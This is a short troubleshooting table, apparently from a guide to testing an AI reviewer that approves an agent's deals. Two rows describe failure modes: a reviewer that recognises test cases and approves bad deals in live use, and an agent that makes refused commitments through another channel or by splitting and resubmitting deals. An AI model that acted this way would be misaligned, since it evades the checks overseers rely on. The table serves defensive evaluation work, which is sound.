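| It follows swapped reasoning against the record | It relies too heavily on an earlier conclusion | Make it reason afresh from the current record |
| It does no better than the cheap reviewer | The cases are too easy, or deliberation adds nothing | Try harder cases before paying for more deliberation |
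| It passes the tests but approves bad deals in live use | It recognises the tests, or the planted cases are unrealistic | See whether another model can pick out the planted cases, and replay real failures |
| Refused commitments happen anyway | The agent has another way to commit, or it splits and resubmits deals | Trace the credentials and messages behind each one |
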